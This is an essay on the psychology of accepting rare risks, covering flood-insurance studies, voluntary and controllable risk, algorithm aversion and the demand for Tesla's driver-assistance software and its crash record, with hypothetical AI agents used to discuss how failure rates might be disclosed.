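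Kunreuther and Slovic describe a survey of 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, about half of whom had insurance. Many did not know they could buy it or misunderstood the terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was. Even those with firm views about the odds, the damage and the price often made decisions that did not fit the expected-utility model. The researchers were surprised that many uninsured homeowners expected no federal aid after a disaster, which counts against the idea that they went without insurance because they expected taxpayers to bear the loss. However, more recent evidence shows that being able to default on a mortgage, and so leave the lender with some of the loss, makes homeowners less likely to buy flood insurance.

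Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, offer an explanation for neglecting rare risks that doesn't assume people are making an error. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. If that effort outweighs what a person expects to gain from insurance, it makes sense not to look. On this view, telling people the probability should remove much of the neglect. In a later online experiment by Kunreuther and Pauly, described in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, participants knew the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and 63% bought insurance in a way consistent with expected-utility theory. This suggests that stating the odds helps, although more than a third still chose differently.

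### Some pay nothing and others pay too much

The formula may describe some people and the threshold others. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4 or $40. When the loss had a 1% chance, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 or 40 cents. This split persisted over 50 rounds.

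An average hides this kind of split. Suppose half of a group would pay nothing to avoid a risk with an expected loss of 40 cents, and the other half would pay $1.60. The average is 80 cents, which makes everyone look somewhat too cautious, even though half of them are not cautious at all and the other half would pay four times the expected loss.

The experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* produced the same split with much larger stakes and very small probabilities. Participants who had only vague information about the odds were more cautious than those who knew them exactly. Fewer of them would pay nothing, and the rest would pay more. How much people worried also explained their decisions better than how likely they thought the loss was.

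Actual flood policies suggest that people who buy insurance are very cautious. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues found that, among more than 100,000 insured households, over 94% chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles (the part of a loss the household pays itself), and 77% insured their home for at least its full replacement cost. A seller of AI agents could face a similar market, in which some customers pay a lot for safety and others pay nothing.

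### Results that contradict the threshold

Other researchers have failed to reproduce the preference for insuring against small, likely losses. Theil reviews several attempts in *To Insure or not to Insure?*. The original experiments by Slovic and colleagues included imaginary urns of 1,000 balls, and a player who drew a blue ball lost points. Theil gave 118 students in Vienna a questionnaire with similar risks, but stated the losses in money and the odds as the number of losses per thousand. About 60% would insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, but only 28% would insure against a 1-in-4 chance of losing 400. After comparing the studies, Theil attributed the original result to the unusual way the urn problems presented losses and probabilities.

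Three economists later tested the preference with real money. Nearly all participants first earned $60 in a general-knowledge quiz, money they could then lose. They made 18 decisions about whether to insure against drawing an orange ball from a basket, knowing that one randomly chosen decision would count. When the expected loss and the relative price of insurance stayed the same, participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. The economists concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, the low probability cannot be the only reason.

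These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically treat a small probability as zero. The participants were shown the odds, the loss and the price, and had to make a decision. Homeowners can go for years without considering the question, which may explain much of the neglect. The experiment is limited because losing $60 from a quiz is very different from losing a house. But it suggests that a failure rate would influence developers more if they saw it when choosing how closely to supervise an agent than if it were on a documentation page, where it would be about as easy to overlook as a flood map.

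### What a flood adds to the published odds

A disaster can make people act on odds they could already have looked up. The American flood insurance programme sets its prices nationally from maps and historical records, and a household's price does not rise because its home has flooded. A new flood therefore gives homeowners little new information, so their response to it is a fair test of whether they had been neglecting the risk.

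In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood insurance policies in communities across the United States. In the year of a major flood, the number of policies per person in the affected communities rose by 8%. It peaked the following year at 9% above its earlier level and then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Even after a major flood in their own community, few additional people bought insurance. A town with 100 policies before the flood would have about 109 at the peak.

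People seem to be reacting to a vivid event more than carefully revising their estimate of the odds. The number of policies rose by about the same amount after cheap floods as after expensive ones. It also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. This increase did not depend on whether the dry community had a similar history of floods, which would have made the news more relevant to it.

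Gallagher found that people who considered all the floods since 1958 would not have behaved this way. The pattern is consistent with people forgetting old floods, or with newcomers never having known about them. The effect faded faster in growing communities, which supports the newcomer explanation, but it was no smaller or larger in counties where many people moved in. Government rules may also contribute, because people who accept federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance, but they can hardly explain the increase in communities that had not flooded.

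The caution does not always fade. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) examines insurance after a severe storm. The increase in insurance disappeared within three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. People outside the zone may have learned more from the storm, since their homes still faced a substantial risk. If the comparison holds for AI agents, developers might remain careful after an accident that reveals a new kind of failure, but soon relax after one that confirms a known failure rate.

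### One use or a lifetime of uses

Whether people take a risk seriously can also depend on the period over which it is stated. In the seat-belt study, more volunteers expected to change their habits after seeing the lifetime risk than after seeing the risk per trip. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 78% favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 54% of those who saw the single-trip figures. When both groups later saw both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument for belts more convincing.

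The weighting function predicts the reverse. Kunreuther and Slovic convert a house's 1% chance of flooding each year into a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years. The formula gives the yearly risk four times its proper weight, but the 25-year risk only about 1.2 times. A homeowner should therefore be more willing to overpay for one year of insurance than for 25 years. The threshold account correctly predicts that people are more cautious when given the 25-year figure, because that probability is high enough for them to notice.

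The seat-belt study is weak evidence by itself, but later work is more convincing. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, cite research suggesting that television and radio messages about lifetime risk can increase actual belt use. Chaudhry and colleagues ran six high-stakes experiments in which people decided repeatedly and saw the results, and found that the effect persisted at the same size. This is encouraging for disclosure, since a developer who uses an agent every day also decides repeatedly and sees the results.

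### What publishing an agent's failure rate could do

Developers lack a credible failure rate for ordinary sessions, since the percentages Anthropic has published do not apply to them. With such a rate, a careful buyer could compare two agents or decide which databases an agent should not touch. Kunreuther and Pauly argue that people may ignore a small risk because finding out its probability takes effort, so some people who now ignore the risk might use the rate if they could get it without effort.

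But buyers would probably undervalue improvements in an agent's safety. Suppose a company reduces its agent's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss falls by 90%, but under the weighting function it would count only about 80% less in buyers' decisions. A customer who already treated 1 in 1,000 as zero would see no improvement. Companies would therefore face less market pressure to reduce failures than the published failure rates justify.

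Stating the probability could even make some people less careful. If developers now have only a vague sense that agents sometimes destroy data, an exact figure of 1 in 10,000 might reassure them, as exact odds did in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*. That would help people who were too frightened to use a worthwhile tool, but someone whose agent can reach irreplaceable records might take too few precautions and lose them.

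A seller could also choose whether to state the risk per session or per year. If 1 in 10,000 sessions fails, a developer who runs five sessions a day on 250 days a year has a 12% chance of at least one failure that year. Developers are more likely to notice the yearly figure, but it could deter one who would save $37,500 a year against an expected loss of $2,500. Showing the yearly benefit and the yearly risk together would be fairer.

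People's willingness to use a safeguard also depends on how it is described. In an experiment that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in their 1985 review, students read about a vaccine that would reduce their risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. 40% said they would get vaccinated when the vaccine was described as protecting half of those who took it, compared with 57% when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains. A company could similarly make an agent's safeguard more appealing by saying that it blocks one type of deletion completely rather than that it halves the number of deletions.

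People may also fail to notice what is missing from a safety report. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. People judged it about equally complete whether or not half the causes were missing, and professional mechanics did little better. An AI company could accurately report how often its agent deletes files by mistake and still leave users unaware that the agent might also send confidential data to the wrong person.

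A published failure rate can't include the size of the loss, because that differs from user to user. Users may also assume that the average rate doesn't apply to them, since most people think they are less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use.

Disclosure may have the most effect on buyers who are responsible for many users. Slovic and colleagues noted that public safety officials take road risks more seriously than motorists do because officials consider all trips together. A company whose 1,000 developers each run five agent sessions a day would expect a 1-in-10,000 failure about once every two working days. Its managers would find that number much harder to ignore than any one developer would.

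## Why people tolerate risks they choose and control

Even when the probability of a risk is clearly stated, people's willingness to accept it also depends on how they came to face it. Someone who skis every winter may object to a food preservative that is far less likely to kill them. The expected-loss rule leaves out this difference, since p × L is the same whether a person chose the risk or had no say in it.

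### Starr's factor of a thousand

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure from accident records how much more risk people accept when they choose it. Starr assumed that society had found acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths by trial and error. The death rate of a long-established activity would then show how much risk people accept in return for its benefits. Starr plotted estimated risk against estimated monetary benefit for several activities, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary ones. From the gap between the curves, Starr inferred that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Starr also inferred that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit.

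Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with the same data and found little support for the number. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. When they left it out and fitted new curves, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit and voluntary risk with the 1.8 power. These curves cross, and no single ratio describes the gap between them, because each doubling of the benefit would divide the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk by about 18.

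The estimates of benefit were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen calculated from the industry's output that the figure could be about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit means a thousandfold change in the risk, so using the lower figure would move electricity roughly onto the voluntary curve.

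Even a real gap of this size would not prove that people dislike imposed risks as such. Suppose people value an activity at $1 to $1,000 a day, and everyone follows the expected-loss rule with no risk aversion. If the activity is voluntary, the person who values it most will take part as long as the expected loss is below $1,000 a day. If everyone is exposed and must come out ahead, the expected loss must stay below $1 a day. These limits differ by a factor of 1,000 because the people who choose a risk tend to be the ones who gain most from it, even though nobody in the example cares about choice for its own sake.

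### Dread, familiarity and control

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people about risks directly, instead of inferring their preferences from accident records. The participants were members of a civic organisation, the Oregon League of Women Voters, and their husbands. Each participant judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said how much safer each one would have to become to be acceptable. They also rated each one on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, familiar and controllable its risks were.

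Two dimensions summarised most of the differences in these ratings: dread, which was highest for risks that seemed catastrophic and likely to kill, and how new and poorly understood a risk seemed. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread and almost none with voluntariness. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein review this and later work in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* and conclude that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge seem to affect which risks people accept.

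These characteristics are hard to separate, because people tend to rate voluntary risks as controllable and well known too. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans and found a correlation of 0.80 between how voluntary an activity seemed and how controllable it seemed. People's ranking of the 30 risks had changed little since 1978. The dread dimension now also included lack of choice and lack of control, which supports the idea that people fear risks imposed on them. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other characteristics constant, people rated more controllable activities as riskier. With only 30 activities and such closely related characteristics, neither result is strong evidence about the effect of control by itself.

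Participants also said how many times safer each activity would have to be for its risk to be acceptable. The last column below gives the averages for the two groups, one of which had first judged risks and the other benefits. A number below 1 means the activity could be riskier and still be acceptable.

| Activity | Choice (1 = voluntary, 7 = involuntary) | Control (1 = uncontrollable, 7 = controllable) | Times safer it should be |
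|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 7.1 to 12.1 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Handguns | 2.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Surgery | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 to 2.7 |

Participants placed motor vehicles and commercial aviation on the voluntary side of the scale, although Starr had counted both as involuntary. Reclassifying them would leave Starr's involuntary curve with only electricity, whose benefit is disputed, and natural hazards, which have none.

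The table also contradicts a general rule that people accept whatever risks they choose. Skiing was the most voluntary of the 30 activities, yet participants wanted it to be much safer, while they were content with commercial aviation, where passengers control very little. A few extreme answers may have inflated some of these averages, since participants judged the present risk acceptable in two-thirds of all cases. The question was also about society, and the instructions mentioned legislation as a possible response to excessive risk, so a participant who wanted skiing to be safer could still choose to ski.

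### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

A developer who enjoys working with an agent may judge it safer than a colleague who finds it irritating would. Psychologists explain this with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people use their overall feeling about something to judge its risks or benefits. Alhakami and Slovic observed in 1994 that people who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, while people who disliked it did the opposite. In reality, high risks should tend to come with high benefits, because society has little reason to permit something both dangerous and useless.

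*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether feelings produce the pattern. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. For the average item, the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

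In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each, which covered only its risks or only its benefits. One text explained that nuclear power could meet growing demand without imported oil. After reading that a technology had high benefits, students on average rated its risk lower, and this was true of all three technologies. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text covered only risk.

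The effect was not universal. After reading that benefits were low, students did not, on average, rate nuclear power or food preservatives as riskier. Only half of the attempts to change a student's judgment of risk or benefit moved it in the intended direction. When one did, the student's other judgment changed as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The average result still seems reliable, because *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two further studies that found the same strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit across the three technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship across their 30 activities, but they had different people judge the risks and the benefits, so no individual's feelings could link the two.

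The affect heuristic can make a user's errors about benefit and probability reinforce each other. In each session, the earlier agent saves $30 but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying records worth $1 million, an expected loss of $100. An enthusiast might value the help at $45 and put the risk at 1 in 30,000. The expected loss would then seem to be only $33, so the enthusiast would leave the agent running. Neither error would change the decision by itself. The heuristic also means an AI company could make its agent seem safer by making it more useful, even if it failed just as often.

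### Drivers who think they are better than average

People who feel in control of a risk may also think that the published odds don't apply to them. In 1981 Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of others in their group. He found that 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes considered themselves safer than the median driver, although at most half of any group can be.

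However, a driver can be right to claim a lower risk than the mean. If the most dangerous 10% of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other 90% would have, on average, about 56% of the mean crash risk. A driverless car would have to be 1.8 times as safe as the average driver to match them.

A developer could similarly conclude that an agent's published failure rate reflects careless users. This is reasonable if the developer keeps the agent away from important data and other users do not, but mistaken if the failures come from faults in the agent that careful instructions would not prevent. The developer could not tell which is true from a run of trouble-free sessions.

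### Giving up on an algorithm that makes mistakes

People can also be too reluctant to rely on a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants bet on either human forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers for a business school and used real students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before betting, some saw how the model performed on 15 applicants, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and the rest did neither. All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's, at $1 for each of ten forecasts that came close to the truth.

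The model outperformed people in all five experiments. Most participants who knew nothing about its performance chose it. Those who had seen its forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it do better than a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

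There can be good reasons for such a reaction. A person may learn from a mistake, while a fixed formula will repeat it whenever the same inputs occur. One failure can also reveal something new about a technology people do not yet understand. Slovic and colleagues suggest this is one reason the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor had enormous consequences for the industry despite causing no immediate deaths. But these reasons do not justify betting against a model that has just proved more accurate.

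Experience made people readier to take a risk in the button experiments, but in algorithm aversion it makes them less willing to rely on a model. The difference probably lies in how often the failures occur. Predicting a student's success is so uncertain that anyone who watches 15 forecasts will almost certainly see the model get one wrong, whereas hardly anyone would see a deletion that happens once in 10,000 sessions if they used an agent for only 15. Experience would therefore turn users against an agent that often makes small mistakes sooner than against one that rarely causes a disaster. An AI company could win more customers by fixing the small mistakes than by preventing the rare disasters, even if the disasters did those customers more harm in total.

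### The appeal of a little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, looked for a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. They asked 288 participants to predict the results of 20 high-school students on a standardised mathematics test. They told all the participants that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying entirely on their own. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, a third could overrule 10 of the 20, and a fourth saw every forecast and could use it as they wished.

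In one experiment, people were considerably more likely to choose a forecasting model when they could modify its forecasts, and this made their results more accurate. In a second, the size of the permitted adjustment made surprisingly little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. People also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the appeal of control was not specific to machines.

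In these experiments, a little control helped people because it persuaded them to use a model that forecast better than they did. They could benefit even if their adjustments did not improve its forecasts, and earlier research had found that such adjustments often make forecasts worse. The model also had no rare, severe failures for users to overlook. Similar control over an AI agent that could destroy a database might persuade a developer to use the agent more without making that loss less likely.

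If people value having control more than what it achieves, they could pay for safeguards that barely protect them. A careful buyer would pay more for a stop button that prevents nine disasters in ten than for one that prevents one in ten. A seller could test whether its customers would pay more for the better button by offering both and stating how well each works.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

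A driverless car takes control away from the driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either driverless or human-driven vehicles. Driverless vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that consumers were reluctant to adopt driverless cars unless the cars were extremely safe. They attributed this reluctance to algorithm aversion and to drivers' belief that they drive better than average.

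That belief can explain part of the demand without any special dislike of machines. Drivers who think they have half the average crash risk will see no safety benefit in a car that is twice as safe as the average driver. If they are wrong, they will turn down a car that would protect them. But respondents required a car four to five times as safe, so other concerns, such as the loss of control, must explain the rest. Survey answers may also overstate how much safety people would demand as customers, because most respondents had never used a driverless car and refusing a hypothetical one had no consequences for them.

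### Who opts in, who has control and who benefits

These findings suggest that people tolerate a risky product most readily when they choose it, feel some control over it and benefit from it. Driver assistance, which many people buy, meets all three conditions. A passenger in a robotaxi, such as those of the now-closed Cruise service, chooses the ride and benefits from it but has given up control. A pedestrian crossing in front of the robotaxi didn't choose it, can't control it and doesn't benefit from the ride.

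This pattern is more a plausible hypothesis than an established result. None of these experiments varied choice, control and benefit separately, and the ratings of skiing and commercial aviation do not fit it. The pattern is more likely to hold for what people buy than for what they want the government to permit, because buyers have already decided that the product would benefit them.

The pattern does not show whether buyers are making a mistake. Control is a good reason to accept more risk when it prevents failures or limits the damage, as it does for a driver who can brake in time. A developer lacks that kind of control if they can stop an agent but would notice a deletion only after it had finished. If they feel as safe with the agent as they do driving a car they can stop in time, the feeling of control has led them to misjudge the risk.

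A developer's willingness to run an agent is also weak evidence that the people whose data it handles would accept the risk. Customers in the database may not know the agent exists. Unlike the developer, they did not choose it, cannot interrupt it and may gain nothing from the hours it saves.

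## Driver assistance: who buys it and what the crash record shows

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways. It also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights, using only cameras and software to follow the road. FSD offers the choice, control and benefit that seem to make people tolerate a risk. Owners choose to pay for it by the month, can take over at any moment and avoid much of the work of driving. Tesla also has an older, simpler highway system called Autopilot.

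Despite its name, Full Self Driving (FSD) is only a driver-assistance system, classed as Level 2, or partial automation. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that the driver must pay full attention at all times and is responsible even for traffic violations that the system commits.

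Tesla's website carries a similar warning in its fine print, but its executives have been much more enthusiastic. Reuters (2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and compared the subscription to a personal chauffeur for about $3.33 a day. That November, chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla "almost" felt comfortable letting people text and drive, and expected to allow it within a month or two, but six months later Tesla had not done so.

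### How many people buy it

In the third quarter of 2026, 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a paid FSD subscription, up from 55% the previous quarter, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. Tesla counted 1.74 million active subscriptions worldwide, 67% more than a year earlier.

The word "subscription" is misleading here because the total of 1.74 million includes people who bought FSD outright, perhaps years ago. The total excludes free trials, but only about half of the people counted pay $99 a month. Musk's pay depends partly on reaching 10 million active subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026), so Tesla's management has a reason to prefer a broad count.

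The 75% also describes only new cars in one region. In October 2025, Taneja said that owners of around 12% of Tesla's whole fleet were paying for FSD (Fortune, 2026). A year later, Tesla had 1.74 million subscriptions, equal to about 17% of all the cars it had ever delivered. The 17% figure understates demand because Tesla is still seeking approval to turn on FSD in large markets such as China.

The table combines the quarterly figures in Tesla (2026), the company's second-quarter report to investors, with the third-quarter total.

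| Quarter | Active subscriptions (millions) | Added during the quarter (millions) | Change in what Tesla offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 | | |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 | 0.09 | |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 | 0.06 | |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 | 0.18 | Free lane-centring and one-time purchase end |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 | 0.20 | |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 | 0.26 | |

In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane, with new cars. Electrek (2026) pointed out that buyers who want the car to steer itself on a highway now have to pay for FSD. In February, Tesla stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000, which may have prompted some people to buy just before the deadline. Additions tripled that quarter, although Tesla delivered fewer cars than in any other quarter in the table. The new terms probably explain much of that increase. Drivers who now pay $99 a month for FSD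 because lane-centring is no longer free are not necessarily any keener on automation.

The rise from 55% to 75% is harder to explain this way, because it came two quarters later and the monthly price was still $99. Some cars delivered in the spring may have been ordered under the old terms. The mix of customers may also have changed, but this is unlikely to explain most of the increase. If 55 of every 100 buyers wanted FSD, 27 of the other 45 would have had to choose another make of car for this alone to raise the share to 75%. Tesla's North American sales would then have fallen by about a quarter in three months, but its worldwide deliveries rose slightly and it reported its largest order backlog in four years.

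Some of the rise therefore probably reflects real demand. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, noted that people were signing up even though every new car comes with a free month of FSD. But Tesla doesn't publish how long they stay subscribed, and someone who cancels after two months raises the share of new cars with FSD as much as someone who keeps it for years.

Buyers may also be paying for what Tesla has promised. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elluswamy said in October 2026 that customers' cars would get a version needing no supervision around the second quarter of 2027. Tesla now acknowledges that some owners who paid earlier for that promise have cars whose computers cannot support it. When FSD was a one-time purchase, Musk presented its rising price as a reason to buy early. With a monthly subscription,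 drivers can wait until the new version arrives before paying, so the newer subscriptions are better evidence of what drivers think of the present system than the old purchases were.

### What automation is worth to drivers

Tesla's prices suggest that most owners did not value FSD highly at first. The company raised the purchase price from $5,000 to $15,000 by 2022, then in 2024 cut it to $8,000 and the monthly fee from $199 to $99. The cuts followed reports that few owners were buying, according to Fortune.

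Daziano, Sarrias and Leard estimated demand more directly in 2017 by asking 1,260 Americans to choose between hypothetical cars with different prices and features. They found that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. But demand was split roughly evenly among people who would pay a lot, a modest amount or nothing. Bids for insurance against rare losses are similarly spread.

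The price a driver accepts does not show how dangerous they think the system is, just as a wage for dangerous work does not show what the worker believes about the risk. One subscriber may pay $99 a month for comfort alone, and another because they think FSD prevents crashes. If Taneja was right that being ten times safer would increase sales, Tesla is partly selling a claim about the probability of a crash.

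### Thousands of crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. These include crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag or leave a car needing a tow. By October 2026, Tesla had reported nearly 4,000, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. It reported 207 for May 2026 alone, which *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (Anderson, 2026) describes as the company's highest monthly total.

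These totals cannot show whether Tesla's systems are dangerous, because NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how far people drive with the systems on. Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla, accepts that Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's customers. Teslas also transmit crash data automatically, while carmakers whose cars do not may never learn of some crashes.

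The totals do show that crashes are too rare for owners to learn much about the risk from their own driving. If a million Americans used Tesla's systems in May 2026, a number assumed here for illustration, the 207 crashes would amount to about one for every 4,800 drivers. Someone who faced the same risk every month would go about 400 years, on average, before having a reportable crash. An owner would therefore get almost no evidence from hundreds of trouble-free trips about whether FSD had doubled or halved that risk.

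Counts of deaths depend on the period and the standard of proof. Testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature lists 65 reported deaths involving Autopilot by October 2025. Investigations or expert witnesses had confirmed 54 of them, and NHTSA had determined that two happened with FSD on. The Verge Today counted only crashes reported under the federal order and attributed 40 of the 43 fatal ones to Tesla, which had by then reported about 2,300 crashes in all.

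The public can learn little about these crashes because Tesla blacks out the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports, saying it is confidential business information, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Electrek's reporters compared the remaining details, such as the town, the time and the model of car, with local news. By mid-October 2026 they had matched nine fatal crashes to stories that had never mentioned driver assistance. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

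A system can be on during a crash without having caused it. In one of the nine cases, a car left the road at 104 mph, and police thought the driver might have had a medical emergency. In two others, a Tesla was stopped in a highway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind. The system is a more plausible cause in those two cases because police could not explain why one of the cars had stopped, but outsiders cannot tell whether the system stopped it without Tesla's data.

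### What the regulator has found

NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into individual Tesla crashes linked to driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). It also investigates suspected defects across whole fleets, and opened one such investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot had hit several emergency vehicles. That investigation led to a 2023 recall, in which Tesla updated the software to better detect and alert inattentive drivers. NHTSA is now examining whether the update was enough. This is one of four investigations into FSD and Autopilot that Reuters listed as active in May 2026.

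Another investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash, and its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million vehicles and is examining six more incidents. Nine crashes is very few among so many cars, but NHTSA believes others may have gone unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

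NHTSA opened its investigation into traffic violations in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most of them, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem. By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44.

Some of these cars had stopped completely at a red light before driving into the intersection. Others changed into an oncoming lane with little notice. NHTSA wants to know whether an attentive driver would have had time to intervene. If not, FSD gives drivers less control than they think they are buying, even before their attention falls with use.

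NHTSA has also asked Tesla for data that outsiders lack. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to report the miles driven with FSD on and off each month, and to separate owners who bought FSD, subscribed to it or had a free trial. With these figures, NHTSA could calculate crash rates instead of only counting crashes.

### Whether FSD prevents crashes

Tesla claimed that FSD was ten times safer by comparing the miles its customers drove between crashes with the average for American drivers. But for its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, while its national figure included every crash that led to a tow, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell from about ten times to about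 three.

In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the comparison. Including it had made the result look better because drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways. Tesla now claims that FSD is seven times safer, but it still counts only airbag crashes for FSD and compares them with crashes in which a vehicle was towed. If this mismatch inflates the new figure as much as it did the old one, the true ratio is a little over two.

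Even the corrected ratio doesn't show that FSD prevents crashes. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and newer cars of any make are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking. Drivers can also turn FSD off when traffic gets complicated, and according to Tesla's data they use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

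An invented example shows how large these effects could be. Suppose serious crashes happen once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles on other roads, whether or not FSD is on. Someone who does 30% of their driving on highways would average 3.1 crashes per million miles. If 90% of FSD miles are on highways, FSD would average 1.3, so it would seem 2.4 times as safe even though it prevented no crashes. If newer cars also have a quarter fewer serious crashes than the average car, the apparent advantage rises to 3.2 times, slightly more than Benedetti found.

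Tesla's count may also miss crashes. It includes crashes within five seconds of FSD turning off, whereas NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel to escape a dangerous manoeuvre and crashes ten seconds later, the crash would appear in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's comparison. Senators Markey and Blumenthal add in a letter to NHTSA that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

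A common criticism, which traffic researchers made to Reuters, is that Tesla compares one human driver with another who has FSD, rather than software with humans. This is a good objection to the claim that Tesla's software drives better than people do. It is weaker for a person deciding whether to subscribe, who needs to know how safe they will be supervising FSD compared with driving alone. A system that often makes mistakes could still make driving safer if drivers catch nearly all of them and the software catches some of the drivers' own. Reuters also notes that FSD can handle many situations, sometimes for long periods.

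A fair test would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, comes closer to this by comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities and adjusting for road type. Tesla could do better by offering free trials of FSD to randomly chosen owners, then comparing all their crashes, whether or not FSD was on, with those of owners who weren't offered a trial.

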